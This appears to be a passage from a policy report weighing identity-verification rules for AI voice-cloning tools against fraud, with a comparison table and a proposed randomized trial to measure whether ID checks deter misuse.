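South Korea's law was a crude form of this, since users had nicknames in public and the site knew their names. But the site held both, so one breach or one request could connect them. Some people would still worry about speaking if separate parties held the names and nicknames, because a government with broad power to issue orders could connect them. The protection therefore depends on the rules about who may request information and what they may request.

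| Rule for the dubbing tool | Users who show an ID | Who holds the fraudster's name |
|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 40,000 | Builder |
| Check anyone who clones a real person's voice | About 4,000 | Builder |
| Check anyone who makes more than 100 recordings | Heavy users only | Nobody |
| Third party confirms only that the user is a real person | 40,000, once each | Third party, with no link to the recording |
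| Third party issues a code for anyone who clones a real person's voice | About 4,000, once each | Third party, which can match the builder's code |

The last rule seems the best compromise for the invented case. It exempts nine in ten users, spares a two-person company from holding identity documents and still lets the police obtain a name. Its main weakness is that it adds a fourth company to a chain that already depends on three. The verifier's list, like the reseller's, would need a backup in case the company closed.

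### How to find out whether identification deters misuse

Neither the Korean studies, which measured rudeness, nor the banking estimates, which measure money, can show how much keeping users' names on file deters them from misusing AI. A developer could test this by asking a random half of new users for an ID before they clone a voice, letting the other half continue with a payment card, and comparing the number of confirmed frauds in each group.

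The trial would have to be large because fraud is rare. If one user in 4,000 commits fraud, the trial would need about 190,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half at the usual 5% significance level. The dubbing tool has far too few users, but the reseller reaches 2 million, which is enough. Marks in the recordings would help count the frauds in each group. When victims reported a fraud, the developer could read the mark and see which group the account belonged to without learning anyone's name.

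Less fraud in the group with ID checks would not prove that the rule works, because the fraudsters may have moved to another service. Judge and Kashyap describe the same problem in banking, where closer scrutiny of banks gave launderers a reason to use businesses outside the system. A second test would therefore have to introduce the checks across whole markets at different times, for instance in one country a year before its neighbour, and compare how much voice fraud is reported to the police in each. Researchers should also count the honest users who left and the small builders that closed or lost their supplier.
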